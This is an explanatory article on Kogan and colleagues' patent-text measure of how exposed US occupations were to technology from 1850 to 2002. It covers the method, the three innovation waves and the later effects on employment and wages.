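# Leonid Kogan's long-run history of technology exposure waves since the nineteenth century

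## How can an occupation's exposure to technology be measured back to 1850?

Technology exposure measures how closely the important new inventions of a given year resemble the work that people in an occupation do. The economists Leonid Kogan and Lawrence Schmidt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Dimitris Papanikolaou and Bryan Seegmiller of Northwestern University built a yearly series of it for occupations in the United States from 1850 to 2002. They compared the text of patents with written descriptions of jobs and scored how similar the two were in meaning. An occupation has high exposure in a year when many of that year's major patents describe things its workers do. Determining whether those workers gained or lost requires separate data on jobs and wages.

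People have long worried that new technology would put them out of work. English textile workers feared for their living when mechanized looms arrived in the 1810s, and John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1930 of a "new disease" of technological unemployment. Yet most of the evidence concerned single inventions, such as industrial robots or the mechanical switching that displaced telephone operators at AT&T. With one series for all occupations over a century and a half, researchers can ask which occupations were exposed to each burst of invention and whether employment in them then fell.

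The long-run series comes from the 2021 and 2022 versions of a paper by Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues. They introduced the measure in 2019 in *Technological Change and Occupations over the Long Run*. *Technology-Skill Complementarity and Labor Displacement* (2021) gives the fullest account of the method. By July 2022 they had renamed that paper *Technology, Vintage-Specific Human Capital, and Labor Displacement*, after the idea that some skills belong to one generation of technology and lose their value with the next. A later paper, *Technology and Labor Displacement* (2023, revised November 2025), examines the earnings of individual workers and separates labor-saving technology, which takes over workers' tasks, from labor-augmenting technology, which makes workers more productive at them.

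### Four kinds of work

To describe which work technology reached, the authors needed a way to sort occupations. They took one from the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, whose 2011 handbook chapter scores each occupation on six types of task. Kogan and colleagues merged these into four:

- **Manual physical tasks** are work with the hands, the body or machines, whether repetitive or not.
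- **Interpersonal tasks** consist mainly of dealing with people in person. The paper's figures label them "manual (interpersonal)".
- **Routine cognitive tasks** are mental work that follows set rules, such as clerical processing.
- **Non-routine cognitive tasks** are mental work that needs analysis, judgment or management.

Economists separate routine from non-routine work because a machine or program can, in principle, carry out any task that someone can write down as a sequence of explicit instructions. Work that depends on judgment is hard to write down this way, and new technology may instead help the person doing it. Earlier research had found that occupations heavy in routine tasks were declining in the late twentieth century. Kogan and his coauthors dropped the distinction for manual physical work. Occupations that score high on routine manual tasks also tend to score high on non-routine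 physical ones, and the exposure of the two moves together over time, so they averaged the scores.

### Finding the breakthrough patents

Counting patents is a poor way to measure invention because so many patents are trivial. In 2001, for example, IBM obtained one for a system that lets airline passengers reserve the restroom. Researchers usually correct for this by weighting each patent by how often later patents cite it, but the restroom patent has 30 citations and the Wright brothers' airplane patent has 19. Citations are an even bigger problem for a long history because the US patent office has recorded them consistently only since 1947. Alexander Graham Bell's 1876 telephone patent received its first recorded citation in 1956.

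Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, found a way to do without citations. Bryan Kelly, Papanikolaou, Amit Seru and Matt Taddy reasoned that an important patent should be unlike what came before it and like what came after. They had the text of more than nine million patents, and they scored each one by its similarity to patents filed in the following ten years and in the preceding five:

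importance = log(total similarity to the next 10 years) − log(total similarity to the previous 5 years)

A patent in an established field is about as similar to earlier patents as to later ones, so the two similarities largely cancel. A patent that opens a field resembles few earlier patents but many later ones.

The similarity between two patents depends on the words they share, with more weight on rare words than on common ones. Because a new term can later become common, Kelly and colleagues weighted words by how rare they were when the earlier patent of each pair appeared. For example, Nikola Tesla's 1888 patent for an electric motor was among the first to use the phrase "alternating current", which tens of thousands of later patents repeated. Weighting the phrase by its frequency in the whole archive would make Tesla's patent look unremarkable. When they compared it with a General Motors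 ignition patent of 1990, they instead gave the phrase a high weight because it was new in 1888.

The method then subtracts from each patent's score the average for patents issued in the same year, since changes in language and in the quality of the digitized text affect a whole year's patents. The patents with the top 10% of adjusted scores across all years are called breakthrough patents. Because all years are pooled, each year need not supply the same share. A year produces many breakthroughs if it has many patents, or if an unusual number of its patents score far above that year's average.

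The method identifies most famous inventions as important. Kelly and colleagues listed about 250 historically significant patents, which ranked on average at the 74th percentile of importance by this method and at the 54th by citations. Much of that gap comes from comparing patents across eras. After the researchers subtracted year averages from both measures, the average rankings were the 78th and 75th percentiles. The method also misses some major inventions, such as pasteurization and Morse code, which both ranked in the bottom fifth.

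### Matching patents to jobs

Kogan and colleagues used the 1991 edition of the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, a US government catalog with more than 13,000 job descriptions. They grouped the jobs into broader standard occupations and merged the descriptions within each occupation into one text. They also merged each patent's abstract, claims and detailed description into one text. From both kinds of text they kept only nouns and verbs, in their root forms.

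Counting shared words works well between two patents, which have a common legal and technical vocabulary. It fails between a patent and a job description, because the two can describe the same activity in different words. The authors illustrate this with two tiny documents, one containing "dog" and "cat", the other "puppy" and "kitten". A computer that counts words represents each document as a list with one position per word:

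- dog, cat → [1, 1, 0, 0]
- puppy, kitten → [0, 0, 1, 1]

No position holds a 1 in both lists, so the similarity is zero, although the documents mean nearly the same thing.

Word vectors solve the problem by representing each word as a list of numbers, 300 in this case, so that words with similar meanings lie close together. Kogan and his coauthors used a set of 1.9 million vectors released in 2014 by the computer scientists Pennington, Socher and Manning, who had computed them from 42 billion words of web text by recording which words tend to appear near which others. "Dog" and "puppy" tend to appear near the same words, so their vectors are close.

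Kogan and colleagues represented each document as a weighted average of the vectors of its words. A word gets more weight the more often it occurs in the document, and less weight the more documents contain it. They calculated this reduction separately for patents and for job descriptions, so that stock phrases of patent law get less weight in patents and stock phrases of job catalogs get less weight in job descriptions.

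The last ingredient is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors. For a patent with vector X and an occupation with vector Y, it is

similarity = (X · Y) / (|X| × |Y|)

Two vectors that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0. With word vectors, the "dog, cat" and "puppy, kitten" documents score about 0.81 instead of 0.

Three breakthrough patents from different eras show what the matching produces:

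| Patent | Year | Closest occupations, in order |
|---|---|---|
| Knitting machine | 1883 | Textile knitting and weaving machine operators; sewing machine operators; hand sewers |
| Metal wheel for vehicles | 1922 | Automotive mechanics; metal cutting and press machine operators; machinery maintenance workers |
| System for managing financial accounts | 1999 | Financial managers; credit analysts; loan interviewers and clerks |

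The authors chose these cases themselves, so the cases illustrate the method but don't show how often it goes wrong. In slides for the worker-level paper, Kogan and colleagues describe a broader check. They gave GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, a random sample of 10,000 patents and asked whether each technology could perform some of an occupation's tasks. GPT-4 answered yes 86% of the time for the five occupations closest to a patent and 4% of the time for the five most distant. This is good evidence that the extremes of the ranking are right, but the check did not test the large middle. It also used a later variant of the measure, which treats routine tasks separately.

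A patent that closely matches an occupation raises its measured exposure, whether the technology takes over some of the work or makes the workers more productive. One of the patents closest to loan clerks is for an automatic system that screens loan applications, which the clerks did by hand. One of the closest to database administrators is for a faster database system, which probably made the administrators more productive.

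### From matches to a yearly index

Patents have grown longer and more technical since the nineteenth century, so their average similarity to job descriptions drifts for reasons unrelated to the inventions. Before adding up the similarity scores, Kogan and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting each year's average. They then set the lowest 80% of all patent–occupation pairs to zero, reasoning that most inventions have nothing to do with most jobs, and rescaled the rest so that a pair at the cutoff scores 0 and the closest pair scores 1.

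The exposure of occupation i in year t is then

η(i,t) = (1 / N(t)) × Σ ρ(i,j), summed over the breakthrough patents j issued in year t

where ρ(i,j) is the cleaned similarity between the occupation and patent j, and N(t) is the US population. Dividing by population keeps the index from rising simply because the country grew.

An example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Suppose a loom patent has a raw similarity of 0.76 to the job of weaver, in a year when the average pair scores 0.50. Subtracting the average leaves 0.26. If the cutoff is 0.05 and the highest adjusted score is 0.40, the cleaned similarity is (0.26 − 0.05) / (0.40 − 0.05) = 0.6. The same patent has a raw similarity of 0.53 to the job of clerk. Subtracting the average leaves 0.03, which is below the cutoff, so the cleaned similarity is zero.

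Suppose the year has two more breakthrough patents. A dyeing machine has a cleaned similarity of 0.2 to weavers and 0 to clerks, and an adding machine has 0 to weavers and 0.4 to clerks. The year's similarities then sum to 0.8 for weavers and 0.4 for clerks. Dividing by a population of 40 million gives exposures of 0.020 and 0.010 per million people. The table adds two later years.

| Invented year | Breakthrough patents | Population (millions) | Weavers | Clerks | Weavers' part of the total |
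|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 40 | 0.8 / 40 = 0.020 | 0.4 / 40 = 0.010 | 67% |
| B | 6 | 60 | 1.6 / 60 = 0.027 | 0.8 / 60 = 0.013 | 67% |
| C | 6 | 60 | 0.8 / 60 = 0.013 | 1.6 / 60 = 0.027 | 33% |

Between years A and B, the level of exposure rises by a third because patents double while population grows by half. The composition, meaning how exposure is divided among kinds of work, does not change. Between B and C, the level stays constant and the composition reverses.

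The real series behaves in much the same way because Kogan and colleagues subtract each year's average score, so the average pair of patent and occupation scores the same in 1880 as in 1990. Overall exposure therefore rises mainly when more breakthrough patents arrive per head, and they note that their series largely follows the breakthrough count of Kelly and colleagues. The subtraction takes the same amount off every occupation in a given year, so it does not change their ranking, which drives the composition. But if inventions in general had moved closer to human work over the decades, the subtraction would have removed that trend along with the drift in language.

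To calculate exposure for each of the four kinds of work, Kogan and his coauthors took the fifth of occupations that score highest on it, multiplied each one's exposure by its share of employment, and added up the results. An occupation can count toward more than one kind, or toward none. They applied a single set of modern employment shares to every year, so changes in the composition of exposure cannot come from workers moving between occupations. But this also means that the figures for 1880 do not measure how many people held exposed jobs that year.

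### Limits of the measure

The most serious weakness of the measure is that it uses job descriptions from 1991 for every year since 1850. Kogan and his coauthors chose that edition because much of their analysis concerns workers after 1980. For the nineteenth century, it could understate or overstate exposure. The descriptions may leave out tasks that machines had taken over long before 1991, which would hide some early exposure. Other descriptions use the machines' own vocabulary. For example, the closest match to the knitting machine of 1883 is the job of operating knitting machines. A remeasurement from 2025 instead uses job descriptions written for each decade.

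The word vectors raise a similar problem because they reflect how words are used in modern web text. In 1880, for example, a "computer" was a person who did calculations. Such errors should be rarer for plain words like "weave" or "cut" than for words whose meanings have changed, but Kogan and his coauthors do not estimate how much the errors matter.

Patents from before 1976 reach researchers as scanned images that software has turned into text, with more mistakes in older documents. In the *Online Appendix* to their paper, Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues rescanned 1,000 of these patents with newer software. The old and new texts had an average similarity of 0.96, and only a tenth of the patents fell below 0.90. Garbled words make a patent look less like every other document, but subtracting year averages removes the part of this effect that is the same across a year. Scanning errors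 alone are therefore unlikely to explain large differences between occupations within a year.

Patents also leave out a good deal of innovation. Some valuable inventions cannot be patented, and a new way of organizing an office or a factory may never produce a patent. Kelly and colleagues concede that when a field starts to patent more, as software did late in the twentieth century, its patents can look influential merely because many similar ones follow. This could affect the measurement of the most recent wave, which computing dominates. In the 2021 version, Kogan and colleagues adjusted importance scores for technology field as well as year. This should reduce the problem, but it cannot separate growth in software invention from a greater tendency to patent software.

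The measure also omits the tasks and occupations that technology creates. It compares inventions with tasks that already have a description, so it shows only how exposed existing jobs are.

The exposure measure in the 2021 paper runs from 1850 to 2002, although the title-page summary gives a span of 1850 to 2010, the year of the last census in the employment data. The measure starts in 1850 because that is the earliest census from which Kogan and colleagues could obtain occupations. It stops in 2002 because nobody can score a patent as a breakthrough until ten years of later patents exist to compare it with, and the main sample of Kelly and colleagues ends in 2010. For their study of individual earnings, Kogan and colleagues shortened the comparison window from ten years of later patents to five, which extended the measure to 2007.

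## Which kinds of work did each wave of technology reach?

Between 1850 and 2002, technology exposure in the United States rose in three waves. The first two fell mainly on manual physical work. The third reached much further into cognitive work, while manual physical work stayed highly exposed. Kogan and colleagues date the waves and name their main technologies as follows:

| Wave | Main technologies | Work most exposed |
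|---|---|---|
| 1870 to 1890 | Telephone, electric lighting, better railroads | Manual physical |
| 1910 to 1930 | Manufacturing advances, particularly plastics and chemicals | Manual physical |
| 1970 to the end of the series | Information technology | Manual physical, with cognitive work close behind |

The dates are approximate, and the paper gives no rule for where a wave begins or ends. In a separate 2021 abstract, Kogan and colleagues place the first wave in the 1880s and the second in the 1920s and 1930s. An occupation could also have high exposure between waves. For example, the occupation that includes glass blowers had relatively high exposure in the early 1900s, when a new machine mechanized window glass production.

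### The task index

The task index is the weighted sum of exposure that Kogan and colleagues calculated for each of the four kinds of work. For work of kind w in year t, it is

λ(w,t) = Σ η(i,t) × ω(i), summed over the fifth of occupations that score highest on w

where η(i,t) is exposure, as before, and ω(i) is the occupation's fixed employment share. In slides for the paper, Kogan and colleagues give examples of the occupations in each group. Machine operators, electricians and mechanics do manual physical work. Technicians, clerks and programmers do routine cognitive work, while surgeons, managers and engineers do non-routine cognitive work. Teachers, counselors and psychologists do interpersonal work.

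The fixed shares make it easy to follow one kind of work over time. Comparing two kinds in the same year is harder, because the index also depends on how many people work in each group. If the top manual occupations employed 20% of workers and the top interpersonal occupations employed 10%, the manual index would be twice as high even if every occupation had the same exposure. The index is therefore better evidence of how the balance shifted than of how much more exposed one kind of work was than another.

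### From manual to cognitive work

In the first two waves, breakthrough patents mostly matched manual physical work, and cognitive work was much less exposed. According to a 1934 study that Kogan and colleagues cite, a second-wave machine for tying warp threads did the work of about 15 hand operators and needed one person to tend it. Another second-wave machine, which drew threads into position for weaving, replaced five or six hand workers. The text matching links both machines to textile occupations.

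In the 1970s, the exposure of cognitive work began to rise relative to that of manual work, and exposure rose most for routine cognitive work. In the last few decades of the series, cognitive occupations were almost as exposed as manual ones. Interpersonal work had the lowest exposure throughout the series.

In the series, manual physical work remained highly exposed to technology for the whole period, and cognitive work caught up with it. Manual work's share of total exposure can fall even while its own exposure grows, so a falling share does not show that technology moved away from manual work. For example, if manual exposure rises from 6 to 8 and cognitive exposure from 2 to 7, the manual share falls from 75% to 53%, although manual work is more exposed than before and still more exposed than cognitive work.

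The result also holds when all occupations are included, not just the top fifth. In the slides for their 2019 paper, Kogan and colleagues weighted each occupation by how far its task score lay above or below the average, and again found that the latest wave was much more closely related to cognitive work than the earlier ones.

### The technologies behind the shift

The same slides sort breakthrough patents into 11 technology classes by decade. Kogan and colleagues calculated the task index separately for four of these classes: manufacturing processes, transportation, electricity and electronics, and instruments and information. The last class includes computing and information storage as well as physical instruments.

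This breakdown helps separate two possible causes of the shift. One is that computing patents always resembled cognitive work and became more numerous. The other is that patents of every class, including manufacturing, moved closer to cognitive work. In the 2021 paper, Kogan and colleagues attribute the shift partly to the first cause, the growing number of breakthrough patents in computers and electronics. The second may also have contributed, but they do not report how much each did.

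Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) measured exposure again with a different method in *Technology and Labor Markets*. Huben Liu wrote the paper with Kogan's three coauthors on the original series, but without Kogan. They divided the patents from each of three periods into 20 groups of similar technologies and compared each group's share of total exposure with its share of all patents.

| Period | Technologies that contributed most to exposure | Technologies with many patents but little exposure |
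|---|---|---|
| 1850–1920 | Woodworking machinery, railroads, textile and manufacturing machines | Packaging and containers, household and leisure devices |
| 1920–1980 | Mechanization, including drilling and metalworking machinery | Industrial chemical processes, polymers, electronics and communications |
| 1980–2020 | Software, networking and security systems | Advanced circuits and signal processing, pharmaceuticals and biotechnology |

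A wave's best-known technologies were often not the ones closest to people's work. Chemicals and plastics are the clearest example, with many patents but few that resembled anything workers did. Liu and colleagues suggest that such inventions changed production without directly replacing tasks. If so, chemicals and plastics help explain why the second wave had so many breakthroughs, but machinery explains why it reached manual work. The comparison is loose, however, because Liu and colleagues counted all patents, not only breakthroughs, and their periods are much longer than the waves.

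In the third wave, software patents often described office tasks directly, while circuit patents described little that an office worker does, even though computing depends on better circuits. Software therefore contributed most to exposure after 1980, especially late in the period. Printing, paper and copying technology was important earlier.

Order clerks show how specific this exposure could be. In the 2022 version of their paper, Kogan and colleagues find that inventions related to order clerks' work surged between 1997 and 2002, as retailers began to sell online. The most closely related patents include ones for a computerized order-entry system and several customer databases.

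Cognitive work had some exposure before computers. Liu and colleagues match an early twentieth-century calculating machine to the accountant's task of preparing financial statements. Information technology also reached manual and transport jobs. For instance, the patent closest to the work of railroad conductors is for an automatic train control system from 1998. This may be one reason manual exposure stayed high in the third wave.

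### Which occupations were most exposed?

Kogan and his coauthors also averaged exposure within eight broad groups of occupations and compared the groups year by year. Blue-collar groups, such as production and construction, had the highest exposure throughout. From around the 1950s, white-collar occupations made up a growing share of total exposure, with the largest increase in computer, engineering and science occupations. Exposure also rose in sales and office jobs and in management, business and finance, but these groups remained a small share of the total.

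The white-collar rise appears here about 20 years earlier than the cognitive rise in the task index. This may be because the group averages are not weighted by number of workers. Engineers and computer specialists count as a full group despite being a small part of the workforce, whereas the task index gives them little weight.

The rise in computing jobs also calls for caution, because the 1991 descriptions of these jobs share much of their vocabulary with computing patents, so close matches are to be expected. Many of the patents may also describe tools that help computer specialists, as the faster database system probably did.

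For individual occupations, the 2022 version lists the 25 with the highest average exposure from 1850 to 2002 and the 25 with the lowest. These are some of them:

| Most exposed | Least exposed |
|---|---|
| Production checkers, graders and sorters | Funeral directors |
| Punching and stamping press operators | Dancers |
| Machinery maintenance workers | Barbers |
| Lathe operators | Lawyers and judges |
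| Typesetters | Clergy |
| Programmers of automated machine tools | Registered nurses |
| Packers and wrappers | Bakers, butchers and plasterers |

Most of the highly exposed jobs are in factories. Many of the least exposed involve dealing with people in person, which is consistent with the low task index for interpersonal work. This list doesn't depend on the size of an occupation, so it is evidence that the number of people doing such work doesn't fully explain the low index.

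But some manual occupations, including bakers, butchers, plasterers and garbage collectors, are among the 25 least exposed. So are shoemaking machine operators, which is surprising because machines transformed shoemaking in the nineteenth century. This looks like a matching error, and is a reason not to put much trust in any single occupation's score.

Averages over 150 years also hide changes over time. Actuaries, for example, rank among the least exposed occupations, but only about 30 of those years fall in the third wave, so an occupation that computing reached late could have a low average and still have been highly exposed by 2002.

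### Exposure and wages after 1980

After 1980, exposure was highest in the middle of the wage distribution. In slides from Kogan and colleagues, middle-wage occupations are about half a standard deviation more exposed than those at the top and bottom, a moderate gap compared with how much occupations typically differ.

The pattern fits job polarization, in which employment shifts from middle-wage jobs toward high-wage and low-wage ones. The economists David Autor and David Dorn had argued that technology caused this by reaching middle-wage jobs more than low-wage ones. Kogan and colleagues regard their results as confirming that middle-wage jobs were more exposed. They could not run the same comparison for the first two waves because their wage data begin around 1980.

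The rise in cognitive exposure meant that technology had come closer to the work of managers and professionals, but the most exposed occupations were still not the best-paid ones.

### Education

The education series begins in 1950, so it covers the third wave and the two decades before it. For each year, Kogan and colleagues ranked occupations by the share of their workers with a four-year college degree and took the top fifth. They did the same for the share of workers with a high school diploma or less. They then added up exposure within each group, weighted by employment.

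For most of the period, college occupations were much less exposed to technology than less educated occupations. By the end, the less educated occupations were still more exposed, but not by much.

Kogan and his coauthors rank occupations against each other within each year, so doubling the share of graduates in every occupation would not change which ones are in the college group. This matters because far more Americans went to college over these decades. With a fixed cutoff, such as 30% of workers with degrees, rising attendance would have moved more and more occupations into the group. Factory supervisors might have joined it without any change in their work or in technology. Kogan and his coauthors conclude that the gap narrowed because new technologies increasingly resembled the work of more educated occupations.

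The ranking resolves that objection, but growth in professional jobs could still have closed part of the gap if the top fifth means a fifth of occupations, as the definition suggests. Unlike the task index, the education series uses employment shares that change every year. If the college occupations have a constant exposure of 0.02 but grow from 10% to 20% of employment, their index doubles from 0.002 to 0.004, even though the inventions are no more closely related to their work.

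The task index avoids this problem and also shows a shift toward cognitive work. Changes in technology therefore probably helped narrow the education gap. But the published series does not show how much of the narrowing came from technology and how much from the growth of college occupations.

### Could the method have produced the shift?

Fixed employment shares are unlikely to have created the shift toward cognitive work. Modern shares give clerks and managers more weight than they had in 1880, and factory and craft workers less, which makes the first wave look more cognitive than it was for workers at the time. With employment shares from each year, the contrast between the first and third waves would probably be larger. Fixed shares also distort the early picture by giving farm work almost no weight, although about half of American workers were in farming in 1880. As a result, a harvesting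 machine barely affects the index.

The use of 1991 job descriptions is a more serious concern because it could bias the trend in either direction. A clerk's job in 1991 already involved computers, so its description resembles a computing patent from the 1980s. It may not resemble an 1880s patent for a filing device, even if the device mattered to clerks then. This would make cognitive exposure look too low in the early years and too high in the later ones, which could create the shift on its own. But any early manual tasks missing from the 1991 descriptions would make the shift look too small.

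Liu and colleagues tested this pattern using separate task descriptions for each decade from 1850 to 2010. They asked a language model with web search to list the tasks of each census occupation in each decade, which produced about 84,000 entries. They also used newer text-matching software and had a language model summarize each patent. With all of these changes, innovation still mainly resembled manual physical work before 1980 and moved closer to cognitive work afterward, while exposure for interpersonal work stayed low.

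This is good evidence that the 1991 descriptions did not create the shift, but it is weaker for the early decades. Liu and colleagues compared the generated tasks with official descriptions for 1940, 1980 and 2010, and found that they matched much more closely than random pairings did. They could not do this for the first two waves because the government's first occupational dictionary dates from 1939. The language model may have described the jobs of 1880 partly in modern terms.

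Liu and colleagues also advise caution about slow trends in their measure. They set a new threshold for each decade to decide which patents count as close to a task, so scores from the 1880s and the 1980s are not directly comparable. Comparisons between kinds of work within the same decade are more reliable, and the finding that cognitive work caught up with manual work is based mainly on those.

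## Did employment fall in the exposed occupations?

On average, occupations more exposed to new technology later lost employment share relative to less exposed ones. The evidence is fairly strong from 1910 onward and much weaker for the first innovation wave.

Window glass is an early example. Skilled workers made it by hand until two inventions, the cylinder machine and the Colburn sheet machine, mechanized the trade. According to the 1934 study that Kogan and colleagues cite, many plants that made glass by hand had closed by 1905, and the wages of blowers and gatherers had fallen by 40%. By 1925 machines made all window glass, and two skilled trades and one semiskilled trade had disappeared.

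The text matching links both patents to glaziers and to a group of molders and casters that includes glass blowers. The link to glass blowers is clearly right, but the link to glaziers is less convincing because glaziers install glass rather than make it, and cheaper glass may have brought them more work.

Kogan and his coauthors chose this case knowing how it ended, so it can't show what usually happened. To find that out, they compared exposure with later employment across all the occupations in the US census.

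### The long-run comparison

The December 2021 version of the paper uses this regression:

(1 / k) × [log Y(i,t+k) − log Y(i,t)] = α(t) + β × η(i,t) + ρ × past growth + error

Y(i,t) is the employment share of occupation i in census year t, and k is 10 or 20 years, so the left side is the share's yearly growth over the next one or two decades. Exposure, η, is measured in standard deviations, a unit for how much exposure typically varies. α(t) removes whatever is common to all occupations in a census year, so the regression compares occupations within the same period. If β is negative, the employment shares of more exposed occupations grew more slowly.

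Some estimates also include growth over the previous ten years, because an occupation that was already shrinking might have continued to shrink anyway. In their main results table, Kogan and colleagues report these values of β, in percentage points a year:

| Later growth over | Without past growth | With past growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | −0.43 | −0.33 |
| 20 years | −0.75 | −0.66 |

Suppose two occupations each employ 1% of non-farm workers, and one is a standard deviation more exposed. If the less exposed occupation keeps its share, a gap of 0.75 percentage points in annual growth would reduce the other's share to about 0.86% after 20 years.

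An exposed occupation's share of employment can fall even as its number of workers grows. If its share falls from 1% to 0.86% while total non-farm employment grows from 10 million to 15 million, the occupation grows from 100,000 workers to 129,000. Employment shares always add up to 100%, so a fall in one occupation's share must be matched by a rise elsewhere. The regression can therefore show that work moved away from exposed occupations, but not whether technology reduced the total number of jobs.

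Exposure accounts for only about 4% of the variation in occupations' 20-year growth within a census year. The average effect is clear, but many exposed occupations grew and many unexposed ones declined.

One alternative explanation is that exposed workers happened to be in declining industries. To test this, Kogan and his coauthors compared occupations within the same industry, using censuses from 1910 onward. The 20-year estimates were −0.76 and −0.86, so most of the effect comes from differences between occupations in the same industry.

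### Results by period

Kogan and colleagues estimated the 20-year effect separately for each starting census. It was negative for every census except 1860 and 1940, and statistically significant for 1880, 1910, 1920, 1950, 1970, 1980 and 1990. The other estimates were too imprecise to rule out no effect.

The estimated effect on employment was also stronger during innovation waves, but the true effect may have been almost as strong outside them. In the February 2022 version, Kogan and colleagues counted the 20-year periods starting in 1880, 1910, 1920, 1980 and 1990 as waves. The estimate was −0.82 for these periods and −0.53 for the rest, where it was not statistically significant. The second estimate has a standard error of about 0.34, which is larger than the gap between the two.

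The same version follows age groups over time. For example, it compares the number of people aged 20 to 29 in an occupation in 1900 with the number aged 40 to 49 in 1920. These are the estimates by age at the start, again in percentage points a year:

| Starting censuses | Ages 20–29 | Ages 30–39 | Ages 40–49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1850–1920 | −2.24 | −1.70 | −2.13 |
| 1930–1960 | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.62 |
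| 1970–1990 | −0.58 | −0.50 | −1.03 |

The gap between the oldest and youngest groups is statistically significant only after 1970. In the early period, exposure was associated with similar losses in all three age groups. Kogan and his coauthors acknowledge that the greater vulnerability of older workers may be specific to information technology.

### The first wave

The July 2022 version starts the employment test in 1910 instead of 1850. Kogan and colleagues explain that the 1910 census was the first to record a person's occupation and industry separately. Before then, an entry such as "works in a cotton mill" could describe a weaver, a mechanic or a clerk.

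With the later start, one standard deviation more exposure is associated with a decline in employment of 0.77 to 0.87 points a year over 20 years, or roughly 15% in total. These estimates are somewhat larger than the earlier ones. Kogan and his coauthors both dropped the old censuses and began averaging exposure over the previous ten years, so either change may explain the difference.

The change leaves little support for claims about jobs in the first wave, which ran from 1870 to 1890. Even the 2021 evidence was thin, because a fire destroyed the 1890 census records. Without them, nobody can calculate 20-year growth from 1870 or 10-year growth from 1880. The 20-year result for the first wave therefore depends on a single comparison, between 1880 and 1900, and on occupation data that Kogan and his coauthors later stopped using for this test.

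The February 2022 appendix reports a decline of 0.60 to 0.66 points a year for censuses from 1850 to 1920, but that group includes 1910 and 1920, which belong to the second wave. The exposure series shows that inventions of the 1870s and 1880s resembled manual work. It is still an open question whether employment in that work then fell.

### Employment and wages since 1980

Data are much better for recent decades because the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of households, provides both employment and wages for each occupation. Using it, Kogan and colleagues found that one standard deviation more exposure went with a decline in employment of about 1.1% a year over the next five to 20 years, and a decline in average wages of 0.2% to 0.3% a year relative to other occupations. Over 20 years, that adds up to about 20% less employment and 4% to 6% lower wages.

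Occupations in the top fifth of exposure in 1985 lost employment share mainly around the recessions of 1991, 2001 and 2007–2008. Kogan and his coauthors suggest that employers wait for a slump to replace workers with technology because interrupting production costs them less then.

Order clerks are the paper's main modern example. Before 1997, their wages moved roughly in line with those of similar workers. Inventions for online retail then surged. In the 2021 version, order clerks' average annual wages had fallen by nearly $30,000 by 2007 relative to those of personnel and library clerks. In the 2022 version, Kogan and colleagues compared order clerks with all other clerks and found a relative wage decline of about 20% by 2010. The second comparison is more reliable because it does not depend on the choice of two small occupations.

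Autor and Dorn had already ranked occupations' vulnerability to technology by the amount of routine work, and the economist Michael Webb had done so using patents for robots and software. Kogan and colleagues tested whether their index added anything to these measures. One standard deviation more exposure in 1980 predicted a decline in employment of 0.79 points a year through 2012. The estimated decline was 0.82 points after they included the routine, robot and software measures and a measure of how easily work can move abroad. The index therefore contains information that the others lack. Robot exposure also predicted job losses, so the index does not replace all the other measures.

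Average wages can mislead because they depend on who stays in an occupation. If the lowest-paid clerks lose their jobs, the average wage rises even if nobody gets a raise. Kogan and his coauthors therefore linked survey answers to tax records and followed individual workers, including those who changed jobs.

In the 2022 version, Kogan and colleagues found that a one standard deviation increase in exposure was associated with about 2% lower earnings over the next five years. The loss was about 2.5% in occupations heavy in manual physical or routine cognitive tasks and 0.8% in those heavy in interpersonal tasks. The highest-paid workers in an occupation lost more than twice the average, possibly because their high pay reflected skill with the older technology.

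### Did technology cause the losses?

Exposure could predict job losses without causing them. Suppose fewer people want to be weavers. Employers have to pay more to hire weavers, which gives inventors a reason to develop better looms. Employment in weaving then falls after a burst of loom patents, but the original cause is the shortage of weavers.

Kogan and colleagues reply that a shortage of workers should raise wages, whereas wages in exposed occupations fell. This is a good answer for the period since 1980, but their wage data do not go back further, so a shortage is still a possible explanation for the second wave.

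Falling wages also don't rule out every other cause. Import competition, for instance, could reduce both employment and wages in an occupation while its employers looked for ways to automate. In the November 2025 revision of their worker-level paper, Kogan and colleagues address this kind of problem by using only the part of exposure they could predict from older inventions in other fields.

Kogan and his coauthors predicted each occupation's exposure in two steps. First, they predicted the number of breakthrough patents in each technology class from breakthroughs in other classes 5 to 20 years earlier. An advance in electronics, for example, might lead to later advances in printing. They then used earlier patents to estimate how closely each class's inventions in an industry matched each occupation's tasks. Combining the two gives a prediction that should not depend on the occupation's current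 troubles.

Estimates based on predicted exposure were close to the original ones. Kogan and his coauthors also found little sign that workers' past wage growth predicted later exposure. These results make a causal effect since about 1980 much more plausible. They still depend on the assumption, which nobody can fully test, that the older inventions had no other connection to later changes in the same jobs.

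### Labor-saving and labor-augmenting technology

The original index does not separate labor-saving from labor-augmenting inventions, so the average effect could hide large losses from some technologies and gains from others.

In the 2022 version, Kogan and colleagues tried to find out how much this matters. They used software to extract 500 topics from the text of patents issued since 1976, then combined the topics that predicted falling employment into a single predictor. Because they selected the topics for this purpose, the predictor should come close to the best prediction possible from patent text.

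The exposure index did about as well as the two versions of the predictor. One standard deviation more exposure predicted that employment would fall 1.11% a year over ten years, compared with 1.14% and 1.01% for those versions. The authors conclude that the index mainly captures labor-saving technology. But the test covers only recent patents, so it cannot support that conclusion for the first two waves.

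The conclusion also looks weaker for computing. In the February 2022 appendix, an index that excludes information and electronics patents has a correlation of 0.88 with the predictor of job losses, while an index built only from those patents has a correlation of 0.41. Information technology may therefore have mixed labor-saving and labor-augmenting inventions more than other technology did.

The 2025 revision directly separates labor-saving technology from labor-augmenting technology. Kogan and colleagues used GPT-4 to classify each task in the job descriptions as routine or non-routine, and about 62% were classified as routine. They treated patents close to an occupation's routine tasks as labor-saving, and patents close to its non-routine tasks as labor-augmenting. The same patent can be both. For example, a patent for copying DNA counts as labor-augmenting for biochemists and labor-saving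 for laboratory technicians.

The table shows what happened when exposure rose from the median to the 90th percentile, that is, from a typical level to a high one:

| Outcome | Labor-saving | Labor-augmenting |
|---|---|---|
| Total pay in the occupation and industry, over 10 years | −4.6% | +9.1% |
| Employment, over 10 years | −2.7% to −3.9% | Increase |
| Earnings of existing workers, over 5 years | −2.2% to −2.9% | −1% to −1.7% |
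| Earnings of new entrants relative to similar existing workers | No clear change | +2.4% to +4.1% |

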